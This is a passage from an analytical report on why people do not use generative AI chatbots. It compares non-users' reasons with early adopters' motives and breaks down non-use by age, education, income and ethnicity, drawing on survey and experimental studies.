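Some non-users object to generative AI itself, and would do so even if they had a use for it. The clearest figures come from workplaces, where researchers can exclude people without access. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. In organisations that provide AI tools, 43% of the employees who don't use them said they were ethically opposed to using AI, compared with 25% of those who use them infrequently. Among the non-users, 39% did not believe AI could help with their work, and 46% preferred to keep working as they do now.

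*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorts the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting generative AI. The environment came up 25 times, and the conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models, came up 24 times. General mistrust came up 13 times, and worries about bad code, professional standards and lost skills came up 12 times in total. One scientist who mentioned the environment would use AI only "if I am desperate", which makes that person a limiter.

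Artists object more often to what happens to their own work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with queer artists in spring 2024. The study turned to refusal only after respondents to its recruitment survey proved unusually hostile to generative AI. Interviews like these explain what refusers mean but can't be used to estimate how many there are.

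Other people refuse because they value doing the work themselves. Downes and Mines (2026), in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, describe three kinds of value in effort that efficiency can't replace. Effort develops the person who makes it, so a would-be painter gains little from a generated picture. It also shows other people that one cares, so a condolence letter from a chatbot can disappoint even if it is well worded. Finally, many people were brought up to think that hard work is morally good and avoiding it is not. Downes and Mines argue that anyone who treats refusal as fear or ignorance assumes that efficiency always comes first.

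University teachers who don't use generative AI give similar reasons. Shata (2025) found that their top concerns were a lack of originality and accountability, and that they linked the technology with wider harm to society. Colleagues who did use it worried mainly about accuracy. A better model may resolve concerns about accuracy, but not about whose work it is. Georgia Tech's *'AI Veganism'* similarly compares principled abstainers to vegans, whose reasons for avoiding meat don't fade as they get used to seeing it.

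It is hard to tell how many non-users abstain mainly on principle, because people are more likely to choose a principled reason from a list than to give one unprompted. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes a survey by the chatbot company Inflection AI of about 100 US adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. Asked why in their own words, most said they had no use for one, and about 7% mentioned the environment. When they saw a list of 25 reasons a few screens later, 62% ticked the environment, more than any other reason.

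Kaye thinks the environment stands in for a vaguer distrust of AI companies. That may be so, but the two questions also differed. The first was about the past week, and someone who sincerely dislikes data centres may have gone that week without a chatbot simply because they had no need for one. The sample is small, and about one in ten of these "non-users" said they occasionally use chatbots. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any high figure for principled refusal that comes from asking people to choose reasons from a list.

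### Do the objections rest on mistakes?

People who refuse AI on principle are often told that they have their facts wrong, and some of their objections do depend on facts. ACCU's *Why I Don't Use AI*, an essay published by a programmers' association, gives four objections: environmental damage, the exploitation of low-paid workers in training AI, biased and incorrect results, and the unfair use of creative work. On the first, it notes that data centres use almost a fifth of Ireland's electricity. But data centres also store photographs and stream films, so AI's share is smaller than that, and the figure doesn't measure how much one person's questions add. An objection to incorrect results can also be out of date if the person last tried a chatbot in 2023.

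*Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) argues that even one person's use matters, because AI companies track usage to see whether people want their products, so any use encourages them to continue and adds to their power. But one abstainer among hundreds of millions of users changes the usage figures as little as they change electricity use. The argument is stronger as a case for a boycott, or for not wanting to take part. As the essay acknowledges, it also applies only to commercial models, not to an open-source model trained with people's consent.

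Correcting the facts may change few minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would still oppose it if the consequences turned out to be good, which psychologists treat as a sign of moral conviction. People's attitudes to the different uses were also so closely correlated that a single general attitude explained them best. Yet those who saw AI as a moral issue mostly gave practical reasons for their view.

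Either 75 or 573 days later, the researchers gave some of the same people a task in which using AI would have helped. People whose earlier answers were one standard deviation more moralized used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than most surveys offer, because the researchers measured the attitude first and then recorded what people did. Something else, such as a general dislike of new technology, could still have caused both the moralized attitude and the lower use.

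A summary by the researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), goes further and describes opponents who give several reasons, "each one dissolving under mild scrutiny", as people who are probably feeling and not thinking. The findings don't support so strong a claim. If someone objects to AI because they believe companies took artists' work without permission, its usefulness shouldn't change their mind. Their indifference to consequences follows from their argument, so it can't show that they lack one. In a separate essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that such a position could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI.

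The reply therefore works only against people who refuse because of a factual mistake, such as overestimating how much water a chatbot uses. It doesn't answer people who refuse because they want to write their own letters.

### Users who decline in particular situations

Many people who use generative AI refuse to use it for certain things. Wells, Steffen and colleagues (2025) studied this at Brigham Young University in Utah in *Resistance to Generative AI*. They first asked experienced users to describe situations in which they had chosen not to use the tools, and why. They then used the answers to build a second survey, which asked participants to rate how likely they were to use or avoid generative AI in each situation and how much various concerns troubled them. The situations included schoolwork, poems, medical and financial advice, eulogies and major life decisions.

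Concerns about output quality, ethics and the loss of human connection predicted avoidance. People with a greater need for social connection also behaved differently. BYU's news release adds a fourth concern, that the tools may be unsafe or misuse private data. The second survey measured what people expected to do in hypothetical situations, which may differ from what they do in real ones.

Wells and colleagues studied non-use after adoption, such as why someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe might still write a wedding speech alone. Pew and Eurostat would count people like their participants as users, so the study can't explain why half of American adults don't use chatbots. BYU's release misdescribes the participants by presenting the findings as reasons why "non-users" stay away, and KSL's *BYU study examines why people are reluctant to use artificial intelligence* repeats that account.

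Other studies find the same selectiveness. Mueller and Bruhin (2025), in *Developer Resistance to Generative AI Adoption*, found that software developers readily use the tools for tasks of medium complexity but often reject them for very simple and very complex ones. Axios' *The AI resisters* (2025) reports a survey by the career network Handshake, in which final-year college students' top reason for avoiding AI for some brainstorming, writing and research was that they thought it important to do the work themselves, much as Downes and Mines would expect.

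Outside pressure can also make people use generative AI when they would rather abstain. The professional artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to avoid it as a form of resistance. Some of their employers and clients also disliked it, but others pressed them to use it, and some artists had to comply. Wyatt's typology leaves out these reluctant users because it covers only non-users, and a survey that measures only use would not distinguish them from enthusiasts.

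## How do non-users' reasons compare with early adopters' motives?

The first people to use ChatGPT mostly wanted to get things done more easily or to find out what it could do. The two most common reasons for non-use, having no need of generative AI and having no interest in it, are only roughly the opposite of these motives, because researchers asked the two groups different questions about three years apart and many early adopters had the same worries as non-users.

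### Choosing media to meet needs

Research on early adopters' motives often starts from uses and gratifications, an approach to media that Jay Blumler and Elihu Katz set out in a 1974 book. They asked how audiences use media, whereas much of the earlier research had examined how media affect audiences. In their account, people actively choose whatever best meets their needs, such as following the news or feeling less lonely. A television series can therefore compete with a phone call to a friend as a way to fill an empty evening. Researchers study these choices largely by asking people for their reasons, which assumes that people know them.

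ChatGPT doesn't fit this account well because people had to work out for themselves which needs it could meet. OpenAI released it for research and gave no clear guidance on what to do with it, as Skjuve, Brandtzaeg and Følstad point out in *Why do people use ChatGPT?* Some people found uses they hadn't been looking for. One of their participants started with "just a fun experiment" and ended up using ChatGPT to study. Trying a technology can evidently create a need as well as result from one. People who have never tried a chatbot can only report the needs they already know about.

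### What drew the first users

Skjuve and colleagues ran their survey from 23 to 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who had used ChatGPT, spoke fluent English and lived in the UK, the US or Ireland. They removed 86 of the 283 respondents, including 59 who had too little experience of ChatGPT and 23 who had mistaken it for something else, such as a customer-service chat.

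The remaining 197 were mostly British, had an average age of 34, and included 123 men and 69 women. About 83% had higher education. Only 4% used ChatGPT every day, and most had used it 20 times or fewer.

Participants wrote two or three sentences on why they used ChatGPT and another two or three on their main reason. The researchers drew up themes from these answers and assigned each person's answers to one or more of them. One researcher sorted all the responses, and another independently sorted 50 of them using the same themes. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the themes reflect more than one person's reading.

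| Motive | Share of the 197 | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 55% | quick information, help with writing or code |
| Novelty | 51% | to satisfy their curiosity or explore what ChatGPT could do |
| Fun | 21% | amusing replies, alone or with friends |
| Creative work | 18% | ideas, stories, scripts, lyrics |
| Learning | 17% | simple explanations, new skills |
| Social interaction and support | 9% | conversation, comfort, a place for private questions |
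| Other | 8% | meal plans, trips, ways to make money |

The largest group within the productivity theme, 67 people, wanted information, often because ChatGPT could handle a complicated question that would have taken several attempts with a search engine. About half as many wanted help with writing. These people did not mainly mean office work by "productivity". Across the whole sample, 82% used ChatGPT in their personal lives and only 38% for work.

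Of the 101 people in the novelty theme, 83 were exploring ChatGPT by trying out questions and tasks, 29 had become curious because friends, colleagues or the media kept mentioning it, and 23 were thinking about the future. One person was worried about their job and wanted to learn about the technology to "possibly protect myself from being replaced by AI". The same fear leads some people to refuse AI.

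Men and women gave similar motives, as did people with more and less education. Participants aged 33 or under mentioned productivity and social support more often, while older ones mentioned creative work, and perhaps novelty, more often. These age differences are tentative because the study made many such comparisons on a small sample. The older group included everyone aged 34 and over, so we can infer little about pensioners.

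### Four kinds of early adopter

Three months later, Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026), in *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, looked for different types of user within the same early wave. They too used Prolific, but surveyed only people who said they could program, assuming they were more likely to have tried ChatGPT. Of the first 1,000 respondents, 56.5% used it at least monthly. They invited these regular users back a week later and kept 344 of them. Two thirds were 25 or younger, and nearly two thirds were men.

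Participants rated statements about ChatGPT from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers combined statements that tended to get similar ratings into six scores, then used a computer to sort people into groups with similar scores. Nine groups did best on one statistical test, but the researchers chose four because more groups separated people only slightly better and would have been harder to interpret. The four types are therefore a convenient way to divide a continuous range of opinion.

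| | AI Enthusiasts | Naïve Pragmatists | Cautious Adopters | Reserved Explorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 25.6% | 20.6% | 35.5% | 18.3% |
| Satisfaction with what it does | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness for own tasks | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Ease and enjoyment | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Sense of human contact | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
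| Privacy concerns | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Use it more than once a week | 72% | 59% | 43% | 33% |

AI Enthusiasts like almost everything about ChatGPT and are the only type to feel much human contact when using it. Naïve Pragmatists value it as a tool nearly as much as the Enthusiasts do and hardly worry about their data. Cautious Adopters, the largest type, find it fairly useful and worry most about privacy. Reserved Explorers don't find that it helps much with their own work, don't particularly trust it and wouldn't miss it. Age, sex and employment did not reliably distinguish the types.

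Reserved Explorers matter most for a comparison with non-users. This group, almost a fifth of these regular users, held roughly the view that non-users express as "no need", yet they opened ChatGPT at least once a month. Curiosity may have been enough reason for them in April 2023. They are also probably the early adopters most likely to have stopped since, and any who did would now count as non-users.

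The study can't show how common each type was among all early adopters. As Gerling and colleagues acknowledge, people who can't program may have had different priorities, and the survey reached mainly young, white Europeans and North Americans.

### Which motives lasted

Motives can change once people are used to a technology, and Skjuve and colleagues recommended following users over time. Later evidence comes mostly from what people type, which shows how they use the technology but only hints at their motives.

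The desire for information and help with writing has lasted. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance, at about 29%, is advice tailored to the user. Examples in UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* include workout plans, tutoring and ideas for a hobby. Learning and some creative work have therefore also lasted as motives.

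Programming accounts for a small share of messages in OpenAI's public usage data. OpenAI notes that these data probably understate technical use because they exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding product. The small share therefore doesn't mean that programmers have lost interest.

People also still use ChatGPT mostly outside work, as the January 2023 participants did. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025. A different study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with coursework counted separately. Health and wellness was a leading personal topic in all four. People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something, such as an edited text or an analysis, according to OpenAI's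 *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

It is harder to tell whether the social motive has become more or less common. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. This can't be compared directly with the 9% of early adopters who mentioned social interaction or support, because it is a share of messages rather than people. If one user in ten sent such messages, and they made up a twentieth of those users' messages, they would account for only about 0.5% of all messages. The social motive could therefore have become more common, even at 1.9% of messages.

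*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a higher figure for self-expression, 17% of conversations. Its data came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. These people may not be typical users.

Novelty is the motive that usage data can't track, because a question asked out of curiosity about ChatGPT looks like any other question. It has presumably faded more than the other motives, since people stop exploring what a chatbot does once they know, and by 2026 chatbots were no longer new to anyone who used them regularly.

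### Motives and reasons side by side

The table sets the main reasons for non-use against the nearest thing that early adopters said in January 2023.

| Reason for non-use | Nearest motive | Early adopters who gave it (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| No need | productivity | 109 |
| Not interested | novelty | 101 |
| Don't trust the accuracy | good information; reliable information | 13; 5 |
| Fear that others will judge them | being able to ask things anonymously | 4 |
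| Don't know how to use it | none | – |
| Concerned about personal data | none | – |

Non-users' reason of "no need" is only partly the opposite of early adopters' productivity motive. Early adopters who wanted information already had search engines, but were drawn to a quicker or easier way to get it. Non-users also look things up and write letters, and many who say they don't need a chatbot may mean that their current methods are good enough. The two groups could have the same needs but disagree about how much better a chatbot is than the alternative.

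Italian users' reasons for replacing older tools with chatbots support this reading, because most concerned convenience or flexibility and few concerned reliability. Savoldi and colleagues asked 624 people why they had partly or wholly replaced another technology, such as web search or a writing assistant like Grammarly, with a chatbot. Convenience accounted for 38% of the answers, flexibility and personalisation for 30%, accuracy for 19%, reliability for 8% and transparency for 2%.

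A non-user who distrusts a chatbot's answers and a user who likes its convenience may therefore agree about how accurate it is. In the same survey, 39.5% of users said they had encountered errors or biased examples in chatbots' answers. Users also agreed more strongly than non-users that language technologies can reproduce biases and stereotypes, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.56 on a scale from −2 to 2. The exact numbers may not hold for Italians in general, but ignorance of the flaws does not explain why these users turned to chatbots.

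Novelty and "not interested" are even less comparable. In January 2023 a person could be curious about ChatGPT just because people had suddenly started talking about it. By February 2026, when Pew surveyed non-users, they had been hearing about chatbots for three years. Someone who isn't interested now might well have tried one in the first weeks, satisfied their curiosity and stopped.

Some motives of early adopters are the opposite of reasons for non-use that the large surveys don't list. Early adopters used ChatGPT to write stories and lyrics, while some artists refuse to. Others enjoyed talking to it, while some non-users avoid it because they want human contact.

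### Attractions and worries as separate factors

Non-users' concerns about data protection and their lack of skill have no counterpart among early adopters' motives, and their distrust has only a weak one. Part of the explanation is that nobody starts using a chatbot just because it keeps their data safe, so people rarely mention the absence of a worry when researchers ask why they use something.

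The information-systems researcher Ronald Cenfetelli built a theory on this asymmetry in 2004. He distinguished enablers, which encourage use when they are present and discourage it when they are absent, from inhibitors, which can only discourage it. Usefulness is an enabler. Frequent interruptions might be an inhibitor, since they can drive people away from a program, but no one would choose a program merely because it doesn't interrupt. In this theory inhibitors have their own causes and aren't just low scores on enablers, and a person can find the same program both very useful and very intrusive. The technology acceptance model doesn't distinguish inhibitors from enablers.

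If the theory is right, removing a worry won't be enough to attract someone who sees no use for a chatbot. For example, a retired person who has nothing to write to a chatbot would still have no reason to use one, even if companies guaranteed never to read their messages.

Theories of this kind face an old objection. In 1959 the psychologist Frederick Herzberg and his colleagues reported on about 200 engineers and accountants who had described times when they felt especially good or bad about their jobs. The good times mostly involved achievement and recognition, and the bad ones company policy and supervision. Herzberg concluded that satisfaction and dissatisfaction have separate sources. Victor Vroom, another psychologist, replied that people like to credit themselves for what goes well and blame others for what goes badly, so Herzberg's way of asking could alone have produced the difference.

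Much the same objection applies to comparing users' motives with non-users' reasons. If researchers ask one group what attracts them and the other what puts them off, they will get a list of attractions and a list of worries, whether or not the two are separate. Measuring both in the same people gives better evidence.

The typology by Gerling and colleagues suggests that privacy concerns are not simply the reverse of finding ChatGPT useful. AI Enthusiasts and Reserved Explorers had similar privacy scores (4.5 and 4.3, a difference that was not statistically significant), although they differed widely on usefulness. Frequency of use, which played no part in forming the groups, also followed usefulness rather than privacy. Naïve Pragmatists worried much less about their data than the other types did, but AI Enthusiasts used ChatGPT more often. Gerling and colleagues also cite an experiment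 by Noy and Zhang in which exposure to ChatGPT increased both people's excitement and their concern about automation, which could not happen if the two were opposite ends of one scale.

However, the typology included only people who used ChatGPT at least monthly, so it excluded anyone whose worries had kept them away. Privacy concerns may matter little to people who have already accepted the risk but still keep others from starting. The survey also measured no inhibitors other than privacy concerns.

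In their press release, *Beyond the hype* (2026), Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann call the combination of worry and use a "privacy paradox" and describe three of the four types as having significant concerns. But the scores are only 4.3 to 4.8 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and it isn't paradoxical to use something useful despite a mild worry. Privacy researchers call this weighing of risks and benefits the privacy calculus. A non-user with the same worry might decide against using AI just because the benefits look smaller.

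### Innovation resistance

Innovation resistance theory starts from the people who say no. The marketing scholars S. Ram and Jagdish Sheth, who gave it its best-known form in 1989, treated resistance as a normal response to change, since most new products ask people to give up habits that work. They described five barriers, and most reasons for avoiding generative AI fit one of them:

- The usage barrier arises when a product doesn't fit a person's routines or takes effort to learn. People who don't know how to use a chatbot face it.
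- The value barrier arises when a product isn't enough of an improvement on what the person already has. "No need" often belongs here.
- The risk barrier covers fears that the product will fail or do harm, such as giving wrong answers or exposing personal data.
- The tradition barrier arises when a product conflicts with custom or with people's idea of how to behave, as when someone thinks a condolence letter should come from a person.
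- The image barrier comes from what people associate with a product, such as a company they dislike.

The value barrier explains "no need" better than need alone, because it depends on how the new product compares with the old one. It also explains how early adopters and non-users with similar lives could decide differently. A person who searches the web twice a week gains little from faster answers, while a student with an essay due may gain a lot.

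Ram and Sheth's theory works less well for people who have never heard of chatbots, since they aren't resisting anything. It also doesn't easily explain objections on principle. Someone who thinks AI companies took artists' work without permission isn't worried about a risk to themselves or put off by a brand's image in the usual sense. Ram and Sheth do treat resistance as reasonable, but they were writing for companies that wanted to overcome it, so they had less reason to ask whether some people are right to do without the product.

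### What non-users would want help with

Zhou and colleagues asked non-users about their lives before showing them what ChatGPT could do. In 15 pilot sessions with ChatGPT, people who didn't use such tools had struggled to imagine what they might do with one. Showing examples helped, but might have led people to think that those were the correct uses. In the main interviews, the researchers therefore first asked which tasks people found tedious or difficult, what information they had trouble finding and what they wished someone would explain better. They then showed recordings of ChatGPT doing things such as planning an outing with an elderly parent or making a grocery list around food restrictions.

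Researchers interviewed 23 people in nine US states by video in spring 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Fourteen had not used a chatbot in the past year, and nearly all the others had used one no more than ten times. The researchers identified 21 needs from the transcripts. More than half of the interviewees mentioned domestic work, including planning tasks such as arranging care or coordinating several people's schedules. Others needed information about insurance, immigration or a pension that fitted their own circumstances. Some struggled with basic digital tasks. One had given up a nursing degree partly because of discomfort with computers, and another was still looking for a dentist after almost two years and blamed the online booking systems.

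In spring 2025 the researchers asked the same questions in an online survey of 94 regular users and 136 people they called non-adopters. Each person picked the three most important of ten kinds of task in their work or personal life. Non-adopters were over four times as likely to choose physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Regular users more often chose creative tasks, reading and writing, and navigating technology.

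These answers suggest that people who say they have "no need" for a chatbot may be right if their most important tasks are physical, such as mowing a lawn. Zhou and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude that such work involves a lot of planning and coordination, which a chatbot could help with if developers paid attention to it.

The researchers argue that developers learn what people want mainly from existing users. Companies study logs of conversations and pay people to judge which answers are better, and both methods leave out non-users. When the researchers surveyed 500 American Prolific members in September 2025, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. If models improve mostly at what current users ask for, non-users will find little reason to start, and their needs will continue to be missing from the data. The researchers compare this with seat belts, which manufacturers tested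 mainly on male bodies, so women suffered more injuries.

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to non-adopters' judgements when training models and to build tests around their needs. In one such test, a person who is having surgery in a week has to change their daily routines until then. Researchers would judge the chatbot by whether its facts were right and whether the person understood the situation better and felt in control.

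The argument is plausible, but the study establishes only part of it. It showed that the two groups rank tasks differently and that domestic and physical tasks rarely appear in the language-technology research it reviewed, but it did not measure whether chatbots do worse at those tasks. Current users also talk to chatbots about everyday life more than the argument implies. Practical guidance is one of the most common topics, and some early adopters were already asking for dinner ideas in January 2023.

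The difference between the groups may also be smaller than it looks, or have other causes. Of the 136 non-adopters, 98 used a chatbot every few months, so Pew could well have counted them as users. The other 38 had never used one. Nineteen of the 23 interviewees were women, who do more domestic work on average, and the comparison of tasks did not adjust for sex or age. The interviews and the survey also seem to conflict on technology, since interviewees described painful trouble with websites, but in the survey it was regular users who ranked such tasks as important. Perhaps people who find websites difficult arrange their lives to need them less.

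Zhou and colleagues conclude that many non-adopters would like to use chatbots but run into obstacles. One interviewee, whose sister had promised to teach her ChatGPT but never did, said, "I wish I knew about it." But the invitation described the project as a search for wider uses of chatbots, so people who object to chatbots had little reason to accept. The interviews show that some non-users are willing to use chatbots, but not what share of all non-users they make up.

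### What a fair comparison would need

The way the questions were asked may affect this comparison more than any difference between the two groups. Early adopters wrote freely about what they liked, whereas most surveys of non-users offered a list, so a motive that 9% wrote down unprompted could easily be more common than a reason that 20% ticked. Likewise, the 55% for productivity and the 64% for "no need" in Eurostat's survey can't show which has more influence.

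The groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The early adopters were young, mostly well-educated people who had signed up to a research website. Non-users in the national surveys included many people who were older or had less schooling. A 70-year-old non-user and a 25-year-old programmer would probably give different reasons for using or not using almost any new technology.

The surveys are also three years apart. In January 2023, ChatGPT was a free novelty that did far less than the chatbots of 2026, and nearly everyone was still a non-user, including most of the people who use chatbots now. Early adopters' motives in 2023 explain why some people started first, but not why others started later or why half of American adults still hadn't started by February 2026.

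A fair test would ask users and non-users the same questions at the same time, in a random sample of the population. It would ask everyone how well a chatbot could do specific tasks from their week, how good their present method is, how much they worry about their data and about wrong answers, and whether they could use a chatbot without help. It would also ask users what they dislike and non-users what appeals to them, first in their own words and then from a list. Researchers could then compare how common each answer is in the two groups, instead of looking at one group alone. If 70% of non-users and 65% of users worried about their data, that worry would barely distinguish the groups, however often non-users mentioned it. If the figures were 70% and 20%, privacy would be a much more plausible explanation for non-use.

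Even if non-users were much more worried than early adopters, this would not show that worry keeps people from using chatbots, because using one without mishap may calm people's worries. To find out, researchers would have to survey non-users and check a year or two later whether their answers predicted who started.

Parts of such a test already exist. Savoldi and colleagues asked users and non-users the same questions about skills and bias. Zhou and colleagues had both groups rank the same ten tasks and say how likely they would be to use an AI tool that was good at each one, which separates what people need from what they think of today's chatbots. Gerling and colleagues could have supplied a third part. Their first 1,000 respondents included 236 who had never used or never heard of ChatGPT and 199 who had used it but not regularly, all of them able to program. They invited only the regular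 users back, so nobody knows whether the other 435 worried more about privacy or just saw less use for ChatGPT.

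## Who are the non-users?

Non-users are on average older, less educated and poorer than users. Age makes by far the largest difference, but the gap between men and women is small in the latest American and OECD figures. Every group contains many non-users, though, and people of the same age, sex and schooling often differ in whether they use generative AI.

The table gives American figures from Pew's February 2026 survey. Pew Research Center reports non-use by age and race. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports use by income and sex, so the non-user shares in those rows are 100% minus the reported share of users.

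| US adults | Don't use chatbots | Have heard nothing about them |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 34% | 5% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 39% | 7% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 58% | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 77% | 30% |
| Lower income | 59% | 20% |
| Middle income | 51% | 10% |
| Upper income | 34% | 4% |
| White | 54% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 50% | 16% |
| Black | 51% | 17% |
| Asian | 29% | 5% |
| Men | 50% | 10% |
| Women | 53% | 15% |

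### Age

Non-use is 43 percentage points higher among Americans aged 65 and over than among those under 30. Across its member countries, the OECD found gaps of 53.6 points by age, about 21 points each by education and income, and 4.2 points by gender. These gaps are not strictly comparable, because the age gap presumably compares only the youngest and oldest groups, while the gender gap covers the whole population. Splitting Americans at age 50 gives a fairer comparison with gender. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT and 28% of older adults do, a gap of 29 points, while equal shares of men and women use it.

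Many non-users are under 50, partly because that group is much larger than the group aged 65 and over. People under 50 account for about 38% of non-users, and people aged 65 and over account for about 35%. These estimates assume that the four age groups make up about 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of American adults, which reproduces Pew's total of 51%.

Part of the age gap probably comes from whether people are studying, working or retired. According to the OECD, three quarters of students aged 16 and over use generative AI, compared with 41.1% of people in work, 36.7% of the unemployed and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people. The unemployed have no employer to supply the tools, yet they are nearly as likely to use them as workers are. They may have job applications to write, and most are younger than the retired.

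Older non-users are also more likely to be held back by not knowing about chatbots. Assuming that people who have heard nothing about chatbots don't use them, this group makes up about 39% of American non-users aged 65 and over, but only 15% to 19% of non-users in the younger age groups. But this lack of awareness explains little of the age gap in use. Among people who have heard at least a little about chatbots, about 69% of those under 30 and 33% of those aged 65 and over use them. That gap is 37 points, compared with 43 when people who have heard nothing are included.

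Italian data lead to the same conclusion. Gambacorta, Jappelli and Oliviero (2025), in *Exploring household adoption and usage of generative AI*, analysed an April 2024 survey of 5,005 people aged 18 to 75. Among people with similar education, income and other characteristics, those under 35 were 11 percentage points more likely than those over 65 to know of generative AI. Among those who knew of it, the younger group was 30 points more likely to have used it in the past year. About 37% of the whole sample had used it, almost twice the share that Eurostat found in Italy a year later. This survey ran online and asked about use over twelve months, whereas Eurostat asked about three, so it is more useful for comparing groups than for counting non-users.

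Disapproval is a poor explanation for the age gap in chatbot use. Adults under 30 use chatbots most, but in Pew's survey they were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years (48%, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over). The oldest adults were more often unsure (21%, compared with 8% of those under 30).

### Education

People with less schooling are less likely to know of generative AI, and those who do know of it are less likely to use it. In Italy, Gambacorta and colleagues found that, compared with people who had not finished secondary school, graduates were about 16 percentage points more likely to know of it and people with a secondary-school diploma about 10 points.

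The research organisation NORC asked US adults in three polls, each with about 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, how often they use AI for personal activities. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share of non-users fell from 61% to 50% among people with a high school education or less, and from 41% to 22% among people with at least a bachelor's degree. The gap grew from 20 points to 28, but this growth could be chance because each education group contained only a few hundred people. The question covers AI in general, including voice assistants, which may be why these shares are lower than Pew's.

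Most of this research depends on what people say about themselves. Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2025), in *Opting Out of Generative AI*, instead observed what people did when a survey required them to use a chatbot. In September 2023 they recruited 1,636 people aged 25 to 64 from a German market-research panel. They first asked participants about chatbots, then randomly assigned each to one of three tasks about a German renewable energy law.

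| Task | People assigned | Avoided the task |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the law and write an opinion | 458 | 16.8% |
| Search the web about the law and give links | 444 | 30.9% |
| Ask Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and give a link to the conversation | 734 | 51.0% |

About 74% of the people with the least schooling avoided the chatbot task, even though quitting meant losing their payment. Education still predicted avoidance after the researchers controlled for how useful, easy and enjoyable people expected chatbots to be. It was about as strong a predictor as sex or earlier chatbot use, and a weaker one than age.

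Participants were randomly assigned to tasks, so the 20-point difference between searching and using the chatbot must come from the tasks, not the people. But the tasks differed in more than whether they involved AI. People in the search group could type something irrelevant and carry on, and the researchers counted them as avoiding the task. People in the chatbot group needed a valid link to continue, so those without one had to abandon the survey. Ulloa and colleagues argue that the chatbot task took fewer steps than searching and that avoidance therefore reflects reluctance. But only 37 participants had ever used Perplexity, and some people may have been unable to find the link on an unfamiliar website.

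The result for education is less specific to AI than the title suggests. People with less schooling also avoided the ordinary web search more often, and the link with education was about equally strong in the search and chatbot groups. They seem to avoid online tasks in general, while people at every level of education avoided the chatbot more often than the search. When the researchers also allowed the effects of age and sex to vary between tasks, the extra effect of education in the chatbot group fell just short of statistical significance in their main analysis. Education was not randomly assigned, so it may stand in for something else, such as the kind of work people do.

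Avoidance may now be lower, because Perplexity ran on GPT-3.5 at the time and far more Germans have presumably tried a chatbot since. The experiment still shows that surveys will count too few non-users if people with little schooling drop out as soon as the questions turn to AI.

### Income

Among Americans, 59% of lower-income adults are non-users, compared with 34% of upper-income adults. Cost is unlikely to explain this gap, since free versions are available. Lack of awareness explains some of it. One in five lower-income adults has heard nothing about chatbots, and among people who have heard of them, the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 18.

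Much of the remaining difference in use between income groups may come from age and education, because graduates tend to earn more and retired people tend to have less income. Pew's figures don't separate these influences, but Gambacorta and colleagues did so for Italy and found only a modest association between income and use. Their result is for 2024, when far fewer people used the tools at work.

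### Race and ethnicity

In Pew's survey, 29% of Asian Americans don't use chatbots, compared with 50% to 54% of Hispanic, Black and white adults. The difference persists among people of the same sex, age, income and education, according to Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026). The 29% represents only Asian adults who speak English. Those who don't may use chatbots less, in which case the figure is too low for Asian Americans as a whole.

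Pew Research Center offers no explanation. Among Asian adults, 68% have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. They are also the only group in which more people expect AI to benefit them personally than to harm them. Hearing about chatbots and expecting to benefit from AI could each encourage people to use chatbots, but both could also result from using them.

The differences among white, Black and Hispanic adults are too small to support strong conclusions. White Americans are older on average, which could account for their slightly higher rate of non-use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that Black students at one American college were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than white students in the same fields. But only about 23 of the 634 respondents (3.6%) were Black.

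Political party and town size matter even less. Half of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots, including people who lean towards each party. In Italy, people in large cities were barely more likely to use generative AI than people in small towns.

### Earlier tools, and how to read an odds ratio

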